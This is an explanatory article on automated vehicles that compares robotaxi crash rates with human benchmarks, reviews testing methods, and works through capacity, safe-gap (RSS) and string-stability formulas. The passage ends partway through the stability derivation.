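# Automated driving in traffic: vehicle safety and system-wide traffic performance

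## What vehicle safety and traffic performance mean

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated driving system, a combination of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving, at least under set conditions. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. Engineers and regulators judge these vehicles mainly by their own crash rates and how they handle test scenarios. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

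Traffic engineers study how many vehicles a road carries and how long trips take. An automated vehicle matters to them because the gaps it keeps, the way it brakes and the places where it stops affect the vehicles behind it. An assessment may show that the vehicle is safe without capturing these effects.

### A safe stop with a crash behind it

Suppose four cars are driving in a line on a city street, the first automated and the other three with human drivers. A pedestrian steps off the kerb. The automated vehicle brakes hard and stops without hitting anyone. The driver behind reacts a moment later, with less road left, and has to brake harder. The third driver has to brake even harder. The fourth can't stop in time and hits the third car.

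A police report, if anyone files one, will describe the third and fourth cars. By the simplest safety measure, collisions per mile, the automated vehicle has done well because it detected and avoided a pedestrian. The US reporting rules are broader. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the crash-reporting order of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, an automated vehicle counts as involved in a crash if it hits something, if it contributes to another vehicle's impact (by braking, for example), or if somebody alleges that it contributed.

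So the crash can enter the automated fleet's record if the damage or injury is serious enough to report and the company hears of it. The duty to report starts when the company has notice of the crash from any source, including press reports and customers' claims. The second condition is less likely to be met, because the automated vehicle may have driven on and the fourth driver may never learn what kind of car was at the front.

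Now suppose the fourth driver stops in time. There is no crash, but everyone in the line has lost speed, and so have the cars that come up behind them. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives the example of a pedestrian crossing. The same crossing can produce different patterns of lost speed along a line of vehicles, even when the lead vehicle handles it safely.

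The case can be assessed at two levels. Vehicle-level assessment evaluates one vehicle or fleet by its own crashes, failures or test results. A traffic-level effect is a change in flow, delay, stability or crashes across all the vehicles on a road or network. Safety belongs to both levels, since a count of the first car's own impacts would miss the collision between the third and fourth cars. Butilă, Voinea and colleagues (2026) observe in their review, *Autonomous Vehicles in the Traffic Ecosystem*, that early research on automated vehicles concentrated on vehicle-level measures such as sensing accuracy and control reliability.

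The two levels also need different comparisons. For a vehicle-level crash rate, an analyst divides a fleet's crashes by its miles and compares the result with a human rate. A traffic-level effect is the difference between the same road with and without the automated vehicles, under the same demand. Nobody can repeat the same rush hour on a real street to make this comparison, but it is easy to set up in a simulator. Dong and colleagues fix the road network, the travel requests and the observation window, then measure everything those requests generate: the vehicles under test, the traffic around them and the trips still waiting to get onto the road.

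### Flow, density, speed and capacity

Knoop and Hoogendoorn (2023), in *Traffic flow theory and modelling*, define flow as the number of vehicles that pass a point per unit of time. The time headway is the time between one vehicle's rear bumper passing that point and the next vehicle's rear bumper passing it, so flow is one divided by the average headway. Density is the number of vehicles per unit length of road at one instant, which is one divided by the average spacing.

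A single identity ties these together:

flow = density × speed

Flow equals density times speed. If every vehicle on a stretch of road of length X travels at speed u, the last vehicle takes a time T = X/u to reach the end. In that time, every vehicle that was on the stretch passes the exit. The number of these vehicles is density × X, and it is also flow × T, so flow = density × X/T = density × u.

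If a lane holds 25 vehicles per kilometre and they travel at 80 km/h, the flow is 25 × 80 = 2,000 vehicles per hour. The average spacing is 1,000/25 = 40 metres, and the average headway, the time a vehicle takes to cover that distance, is 3,600/2,000 = 1.8 seconds.

When speeds differ, the identity holds only for the average speed of the vehicles on the road at one instant, and roadside detectors usually record something else. If one lane has 10 vehicles per kilometre at 50 km/h and another has 10 per kilometre at 100 km/h, the average speed on the road is 75 km/h. In an hour, though, 500 slow vehicles and 1,000 fast ones pass a detector, and their average speed is about 83 km/h.

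Capacity is the highest flow that a lane or road can reasonably sustain under the prevailing conditions. A lane reaches capacity when every vehicle is following the one ahead, so its capacity in vehicles per hour equals 3,600 divided by the average following headway in seconds. Knoop and Hoogendoorn use a headway of 1.69 seconds for a Dutch motorway, which gives roughly 2,130 vehicles per hour. A headway of 2 seconds would give 1,800. Weather, the mix of vehicles and drivers' habits all change headways, and therefore capacity. Driving software affects a road most directly in the same way, through the headway it keeps.

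### Delay and throughput

The US Federal Highway Administration's manual *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI* defines delay as the travel time minus the time the same trip would take at free-flow speed. A 10-kilometre trip at a free-flow speed of 100 km/h takes six minutes. If it takes nine, the delay is three minutes, and if 2,000 vehicles are each delayed that long, the total delay is 100 vehicle-hours. The result depends on the free-flow speed chosen, since some analysts use the speed limit and others use the average speed in very light traffic.

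Throughput is the number of people or vehicles that pass a point, according to TxDOT, the Texas transport department, which takes its definition from the standard US reference, the *Highway Capacity Manual*. Capacity is the number that could pass. For a whole network, FHWA defines throughput as the vehicles present at the start of the study period plus those that try to enter during it, and includes a separate count of incomplete trips.

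Leaving out those incomplete trips can change a study's conclusions. If a jam fills a street back to its entrance, new arrivals queue outside, and an analyst who counts only the vehicles inside will miss their waiting time. Most simulation tools leave it out, so the analyst has to add it. FHWA warns that omitting queues beyond the edge of the study area can make a road improvement look worse than doing nothing, presumably because the improvement lets more of the waiting vehicles into the area being measured.

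Unlike speed and density, delay also reflects how long a blockage lasts. Once traffic has stopped, speed stays at zero and density stays at its maximum, but delay keeps growing. That makes it the natural measure when a stopped vehicle, automated or not, blocks a street.

### Three meanings of reliability

The word "reliability" turns up in nearly every discussion of automated vehicles, and different fields use it for different things.

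*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, defines reliability as R = 1 − F, where F is the chance of a failure, such as a crash, an injury or a death, in any given mile. In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so R was 99.9999989 per cent when failure means a death.

To a statistician, the issue is how firmly the data support a claimed rate. Kalra and Paddock ask how many miles n a fleet would have to drive without a single failure to show, with confidence C, that its reliability is at least R. The answer is

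n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of going that far without a death. Over 10 million miles, the same fleet would have about a 90 per cent chance of no deaths. A company's vehicle may be excellent, but 10 million miles without a death is almost no evidence of that.

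To traffic planners, reliability means that a trip takes about as long as people expect. FHWA's *Does Travel Time Reliability Matter?*, a primer for road agencies, gives the example of a trip that averages 20 minutes but for which travellers must allow 30 to be on time in 95 per cent of cases. A road that is slow every day can be more reliable than one that is usually clear but occasionally blocked by a crash, because people know to leave early.

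| Meaning of "reliable" | What it describes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system rarely fails | The vehicle | Safety tests, crash records, mandatory incident reports |
| The data pin down the crash rate | The evidence | Crash records, once the mileage is large enough |
| Travel times are predictable | The road | Incidents in which vehicles blocked streets; simulations and benchmarks that measure delay |

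Traffic theory and experiments with lines of real cars don't fit neatly into any row. They cover headways and how disturbances spread, which affect the predictability of travel times only indirectly, by changing how easily traffic breaks down. Other studies relate traffic flow conditions to the crash rate, usually for all vehicles together.

Vehicle safety and traffic performance can also conflict. A vehicle that stops whenever its software has low confidence will rarely hit anything, but it will make the journeys of everyone behind it less predictable.

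### Driver assistance and full automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most regulators use, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Features below Level 3 are driver support features, which do part of the driving while a human does the rest and supervises. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed or a set gap to the vehicle ahead, is a Level 1 feature, so the person using it is still the driver even if they stop watching the road.

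From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures, within the area and conditions it was designed for. Most real-world deployments, including robotaxis, are at Level 4. Level 5 has no such limits. The level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 1 on one road and Level 3 on another.

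When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it enters a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle can stop on a shoulder, in a car park or even in an active lane of traffic. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank these places because the term does not specify which of them qualify.

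The line between assistance and automation matters because much of the evidence about traffic comes from adaptive cruise control (ACC), while much of the evidence about crashes comes from robotaxis. How far the ACC findings apply to robotaxis is open to dispute. Butilă and colleagues argue that systems up to Level 2 do not fundamentally change how traffic flows, and they limit traffic-level analysis to Levels 3 to 5. Knoop and Hoogendoorn take nearly the opposite view, arguing that from Level 2, where the car chooses its own speed and position, analysts should study the car's driving behaviour as well as the driver's.

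Knoop and Hoogendoorn have the stronger argument on car-following, because capacity depends on headways, whether a driver or a system sets them, and ACC sets them. But ACC evidence doesn't apply to much else about robotaxis. A robotaxi also decides when to yield, when to change lanes and where to pull over, and its software may follow other cars quite differently from a production cruise control. Likewise, a low crash rate for robotaxis is no guide to the safety of cars with ACC, where a human still does most of the driving.

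### How driving and traffic affect each other

The way an automated vehicle drives affects the traffic around it. Butilă and colleagues describe how a vehicle that is uncertain about what its sensors detect brakes earlier, keeps a larger gap and waits longer before moving into one. This can lower the risk of a collision, particularly with pedestrians and cyclists, but it can also add delay, let fewer vehicles through each junction and produce more minor conflicts with assertive human drivers. A vehicle's driving also affects the line of cars behind it, and the outcome there depends on string stability, the property that a disturbance in speed shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

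Traffic conditions, in turn, affect crash risk. At the back of a queue, moving cars approach stopped ones. FHWA lists fewer primary and secondary crashes among the benefits of reducing congestion. Secondary crashes happen in the disruption caused by an earlier crash. In the example of the four cars on the city street, a hard stop could lead to a collision that blocks a lane, and another car could then run into the queue that forms.

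Traffic conditions also affect the automated fleet's own crash rate. A vehicle that drives mostly at quiet hours meets fewer sudden queues than one that drives through rush hour, so its crash rate will reflect when it drives as well as the quality of its software. A fair comparison with human drivers therefore has to match the roads and the times of day.

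## Crash records and safety tests of automated vehicles

Engineers can test an automated vehicle in simulation or on a track before it enters service, and analysts can count its crashes once it is in use. With either method, they decide in advance which events count against the vehicle. A crash farther back in the line of traffic, or a blocked lane, can appear in the results only if they chose to count such events.

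### Waymo's crash rate

Most of the crash evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that operates in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark on a web page that it updates as new federal crash reports come in. By the end of June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

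| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected at the human rate | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the last column come from applying a Poisson model, the usual one for counts of rare events, to the crash counts implied by Waymo's published rates and percentages. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wide because it is based on three crashes, but even the smallest reduction within it is 85 per cent. Chance can't explain gaps of this size, but a bad benchmark might, so the human benchmark deserves more scrutiny than the robotaxi data.

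*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers. The working group included staff from Waymo and Cruise, as well as academics and insurers' researchers. Much of the advice concerns making the two sets of data compatible, and differences in reporting are the hardest part. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, whereas until 2025 a robotaxi company had to report almost any contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each party's speed by less than 1 mph in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes.

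To account for unreported human crashes, an analyst can add an estimate of them to the human rate or exclude minor robotaxi crashes. Waymo takes the first approach for injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of these are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

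Comparisons can also mislead if they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with a driver outside its fleet has the same record as either of them, yet it looks twice as dangerous when compared with the one-in-200 rate. Scanlon and colleagues put the difference between the two ways of counting at a factor of 1.8 across the US. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

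### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead discarded minor robotaxi crashes. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh and Kidd also helped to write the checklist, so the check is independent of Waymo's data analysis but not of the shared thinking behind it. They took 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed those on private land, those under manual control and those that weren't really crashes. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

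Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate is 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results agree less closely for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in its own analysis, while the rates in Teoh and colleagues imply 76 per cent fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from location. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS area includes Oakland and the surrounding region.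 Waymo's choice is reasonable for a service that works mostly in dense streets, but this one modelling step changes the human crash rate substantially.

Neither study accounts for the time of day, because the mileage statistics for human drivers aren't broken down that way. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, against 27 per cent of the human ones. This suggests that Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night. If so, the comparison probably makes Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

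Empty cars are a harder problem because they leave fewer people to hurt, and nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal reports on crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury share between driverless and human crashes. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall rate, but the injury figure is still biased.

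All of this applies only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

### Being hit from behind

The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected from human drivers, and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

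In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and other drivers ran into them 13 times. Waymo cars were hit from behind at 0.60 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so their true rate may be no lower than that of human drivers.

Jang examines whether the way automated vehicles brake contributes to rear-end crashes, using a method called quasi-induced exposure that does not require mileage. The method assumes that any vehicle on the road has some chance of being hit from behind, so the number of times a group of vehicles is hit can be used to estimate how much it drives. Dividing the number of times the group hits another vehicle from behind by the number of times it is hit measures its tendency to cause such crashes. The ratio is 1 for human drivers, and Jang finds a ratio of 0.121 for automated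 vehicles, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23.

The premise fails if automated vehicles brake abruptly and so are hit more often than their amount of driving would explain. The denominator would then be too large, and the vehicles would look safer than they are. Jang checks for this bias and doesn't find it. The automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 52 per cent of its rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles. This check is limited because it misses a car that is hit while still rolling after braking sharply from 30 to 15 mph, yet counts one that has been waiting at a red light for a minute. Settling the question would require a record of speed and braking in the seconds before each impact.

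### The miles it takes to rule out deaths

Waymo's record now includes enough injury crashes to analyse, but deaths are much rarer. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r per mile, a fleet must drive −ln(0.05)/r miles, or about 3.0/r, without a death. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from this formula.

Kalra and Paddock argued from this calculation that test driving could never establish the safety of automated vehicles in time, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would cover the remaining distance within weeks.

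Reaching that mileage doesn't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and more deaths raise it further. Waymo counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and says it has not yet driven enough miles to test them separately.

The target also depends on what r measures. Kalra and Paddock used deaths per mile on all American roads, but a fleet's crash record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. If r is set to that rate, a fleet with no fatal crash would need only about 136 million miles. Human drivers at that rate would have had about six fatal involvements over the distance Waymo had covered by June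 2026.

Scanlon and colleagues warn against inferring a matching fall in deaths from the injury figures, because minor crashes do not necessarily have the same causes as severe ones. The mileage also spans many versions of the software, so a total built up over years is weaker evidence about the latest release.

### Tests before deployment

Developers cannot drive a system 275 million miles before deploying it, so they rely on tests and structured argument. ISO 34502, an international standard, provides a framework for testing automated vehicles in defined scenarios. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. UL 4600 covers the evaluation of a vehicle's safety case, which is the documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to deploy.

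In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Michigan, argue that both standards focus too much on the vehicle. They say the standards, like consumer crash-test programmes, examine whether the vehicle's parts and functions work, but that wide deployment also requires evidence that the vehicle doesn't create new hazards for others. They call this property behavioural safety. It covers how a vehicle reacts to danger, and also whether it gets itself into danger or triggers further incidents. For example, they write that when an automated vehicle brakes hard, the assessment must consider whether the driver behind could run into it.

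Their framework has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. For each skill, such as coping with a car that cuts in, the testers take real examples (11,701 recorded cut-ins) and work out how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each possible version to avoid a collision. They grade the risk of each version by comparing this with how human drivers brake, and a high-risk case requires harder braking than 99 per cent of the recorded drivers used. They skip trivial and impossible cases, sample the rest most densely where the risk is high, and run each sampled case three times. The vehicle fails the skill if it collides in any run. To certify a skill from a few dozen cases, the testers assume that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. That is plausible for ordinary mechanics but less obviously true of neural networks, whose failures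 Liu and colleagues themselves call unpredictable.

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate. Ordinary traffic is so uneventful that this would take an enormous amount of driving, so the simulator picks out the most threatening nearby vehicle and makes it misbehave far more often than real drivers do. A correction then undoes the exaggeration:

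crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × crash(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th simulated drive, P is its probability in natural traffic, q is its probability in the rigged traffic, and crash(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle crashed and 0 if it didn't. If a drive is 1,000 times as likely in the rigged traffic as in natural traffic, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased as long as the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Without an automated vehicle present, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is partly a result of the researchers tuning the simulated drivers' error rates towards real crash statistics.

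Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of cases, and it collided in 71 per cent of cases where an oncoming car strayed into its lane. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform, and the researchers accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis now in service. The method can find faults, however, as the simulated drives exposed unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

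The skills that Autoware passed are more relevant to traffic performance. It over-reacted to 81 per cent of the cars that cut in, and it always kept an ultra-conservative distance when cruising behind another car. In 71 per cent of crosswalk cases, it waited several seconds before moving after the pedestrian had finished crossing. It still passed each of these skills because only a collision counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues grade caution separately and acknowledge that too much of it reduces traffic efficiency and invites rear-end crashes, but they don't calculate how long it delays other road users.

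### Events outside the count

The methods differ in how they treat the same four events.

| Event | Waymo's crash rate | Teoh and colleagues' crash rate | Liu and colleagues' competency test | Their intelligence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car hits the automated vehicle | Counts, if it meets the severity level | Counts, if a person would have told the police | Fail | Counts |
| The automated vehicle brakes and two cars behind it hit each other | Doesn't count | Could count, if the company reported it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
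| The automated vehicle hesitates and everyone behind loses 20 seconds | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Grade for caution, no measure of delay | Doesn't count |
| The automated vehicle blocks a lane for 20 minutes and nobody hits it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | May come to light as a software fault |

Waymo has a sound reason for leaving out crashes in which its cars made no contact. Police records don't list such vehicles, so the human benchmark lacks those crashes too, and counting them only for Waymo would overstate its rate. But because they are left out, the comparison can't show whether automated vehicles trigger more or fewer crashes among following cars than human drivers do. Some of these crashes appear in the federal reports, with the automated vehicle alleged to have contributed, but there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

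Waymo responds to concerns about unexpected stops by saying that its analysis includes any crash in which another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo. A stop that only delays traffic does not affect the crash rate, however long it lasts. A company could even lower its crash rate by making its cars more hesitant, and the crash data would not include the time other drivers lost.

Crash rates per mile also do not account for changes in total mileage. Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could offset some of their safety benefit by adding traffic. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. Its own figures imply a larger margin for the trips it takes over, where five robotaxi miles could replace each human-driven mile without increasing injury crashes. But this calculation counts only crashes involving Waymo's cars, so it omits any effect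 of the extra traffic on everyone else.

### The case for counting crashes

There is a strong argument for using crash counts as the main test, because injuries matter far more than late arrivals. At human crash rates, Waymo's mileage would have led to about 841 more injury crashes than it did, 55 of them serious or fatal. If regulators held robotaxis back over delays and human drivers drove those miles instead, more people would get hurt. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause.

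Crashes can also be measured more directly than delay. Crash records show whether an airbag deployed, and police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades in every place where robotaxis operate. Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to prefer outcomes they can observe directly, because each layer of modelling between the event and the number adds uncertainty. Police do not record delay, and measuring it requires a free-flow speed, a boundary for the study area and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

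Crashes are also easier to attribute than traffic jams. A crash report names the vehicles that collided, so a regulator knows which company to question. A jam may be partly due to a hesitant robotaxi, but also to signal timing, a delivery van and the number of people driving at five o'clock. Blaming the robotaxi for the whole jam would be unfair, and dividing the blame requires a model that the company can dispute.

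The point about attribution is the weakest of these, because crash rates don't assign blame either. Waymo counts every qualifying crash regardless of fault, and Teoh and colleagues judged the automated vehicle to be the likely or possible main contributor in only 23 of the 159 police-reportable crashes they examined, across all companies. Analysts accept involvement as a rough substitute for cause because they have a human rate of involvement to compare it with. Nobody has collected such a rate for delay or for crashes further back in the line, but agencies could. The argument from harm is much harder to answer for delay, but it doesn't justify leaving out those crashes. The usual crash rate includes someone hurt in the first car but not someone hurt just as badly in the fourth.

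## Traffic theory: how following behaviour sets capacity and stability

Traffic theorists describe how vehicles follow one another with a car-following model, an equation that gives a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. The gap that cars keep limits how many vehicles a lane can carry, and how they correct that gap determines whether a slowdown fades or grows as it passes back through the line.

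### From gap to capacity

Suppose every car in a lane drives at v metres per second and keeps a gap of T seconds, plus a standstill gap s₀, the few metres that drivers leave between stopped cars. If each car is L metres long, it takes up v × T + s₀ + L metres of lane. Density is one divided by that length, flow is density times speed, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the capacity in vehicles per hour is

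q = 3,600 × v / (v × T + s₀ + L)

T runs from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper, so it is slightly shorter than the time headway, which also includes the time a car takes to travel its own length plus the standstill gap.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with s₀ + L = 7 metres, a gap of 1.2 seconds gives about 2,510 vehicles an hour per lane, and a gap of 1.8 seconds gives about 1,770, some 740 fewer. Flow is also lower at lower speeds, because each car takes longer to cover the 7 metres. At 10 m/s, a 1.2-second gap gives about 1,890.

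In mixed traffic, a lane's capacity depends on the average gap between vehicles. If every car keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s, the lane can carry about 2,080 vehicles an hour. If a fifth of the cars keep 2.5 seconds instead, perhaps because their software is set to drive cautiously, capacity falls by 10 per cent to about 1,860.

Shorter gaps would raise the figure considerably. The international standard for adaptive cruise control allows settings as low as 0.8 seconds (Korbmacher and Tordeux, 2026, *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*), for which the formula gives almost 3,500 vehicles an hour. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, use the same formula but treat the result as an upper limit, because traffic generally breaks down before reaching it.

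### Safety assumptions behind the gap

The shortest safe gap depends on what the follower assumes about the car ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns those assumptions into a formula. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses common-sense duties of care mathematically, starting with the duty not to hit anyone from behind.

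The formula describes a worst case. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as the follower thinks possible, at a rate B. The follower takes a response time ρ to react and, at worst, spends it accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the follower starts at speed v and the leader at speed u, the follower covers v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² while reacting and (v + a × ρ)² / 2b while braking. The leader covers u² / 2B. The smallest safe gap is the difference:

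d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time. If the follower can count on braking at only 4 m/s² while the leader might brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56, or about 83 metres. The table shows how the gap, and the capacity for cars 5 metres long, change when only the braking assumptions vary.

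| Follower brakes at least | Leader brakes at most | Safe gap at 30 m/s | Same gap in seconds | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 | about 1,220 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 | about 2,300 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 | about 4,100 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 139 m | 4.6 | about 750 |

Raising the follower's assumed braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly doubles lane capacity. Whoever sets these parameters therefore also determines how much traffic the road can carry, even if unintentionally.

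The safe gap also grows faster than speed when the follower brakes less hard than the leader, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. With the assumptions in the first row, capacity peaks at about 1,740 vehicles an hour at roughly 34 km/h, whereas under a constant time gap it would keep rising with speed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the leader can brake harder makes the guarantee hold in more situations but also restricts traffic. If the assumed braking is unlimited, a car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a race car: if an automated vehicle assumed that any car ahead might brake like one, its following distances would be safe but too long to be very useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators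 should choose the values. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) defines capacity to include only flows in which vehicles keep their safe distances.

The long gaps make it possible to prove that the follower never hits the car ahead, provided that the follower responds properly and the leader doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards. When the gap falls below d, the proper response is to accelerate by no more than a during the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. The follower begins in a safe situation, and each dangerous spell ends either with a safe gap or with a standstill from which the car may not move until the gap is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a computer theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur.

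The proof deals with one pair of cars at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same moment. Resolving that conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together. In a single lane, the front car therefore only has to stay within the assumed maximum braking. If every driver followed the rules, nobody in the line would crash. With ordinary human drivers behind it, an RSS-compliant car still complies with the rules however hard the fourth driver has to brake.

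### How a slowdown grows

The capacity formula assumes that everyone drives at a steady speed, which drivers never quite do. Researchers have studied whether small changes in speed fade or grow along a line of cars since the early 1950s, according to *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025). For cruise control, the standard model is

acceleration = k₁ × (s − s₀ − T × v) + k₂ × Δv

Here s is the current gap, s₀ + T × v is the target gap, and Δv is the leader's speed minus the car's own. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it matches the leader's speed. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted a version of this model to seven production cars and found all of them string unstable.

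To see when a disturbance grows, let x be the leader's small departure from the steady speed and y the follower's. The gap changes at the rate x − y. Differentiating the model once, to replace the gap with speeds, gives

y″ + (k₁T + k₂) y′ + k₁ y = k₂ x′ + k₁ x

where a dash marks a rate of change. The Laplace transform turns each rate of change into a multiplication by a variable z, and dividing the follower's transform by the leader's gives the transfer function:

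Γ(z) = (k₂z + k₁) / (z² + (k₁T + k₂)z + k₁)

If the leader's speed oscillates with frequency ω, the follower's oscillates by |Γ| times as much, and setting z = iω gives the size:

|Γ|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

The line is string stable if this never exceeds 1. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms common to both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁ (k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2) ≥ 0

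Since ω can be as close to zero as you like, the bracket can't be negative. The line is stable exactly when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

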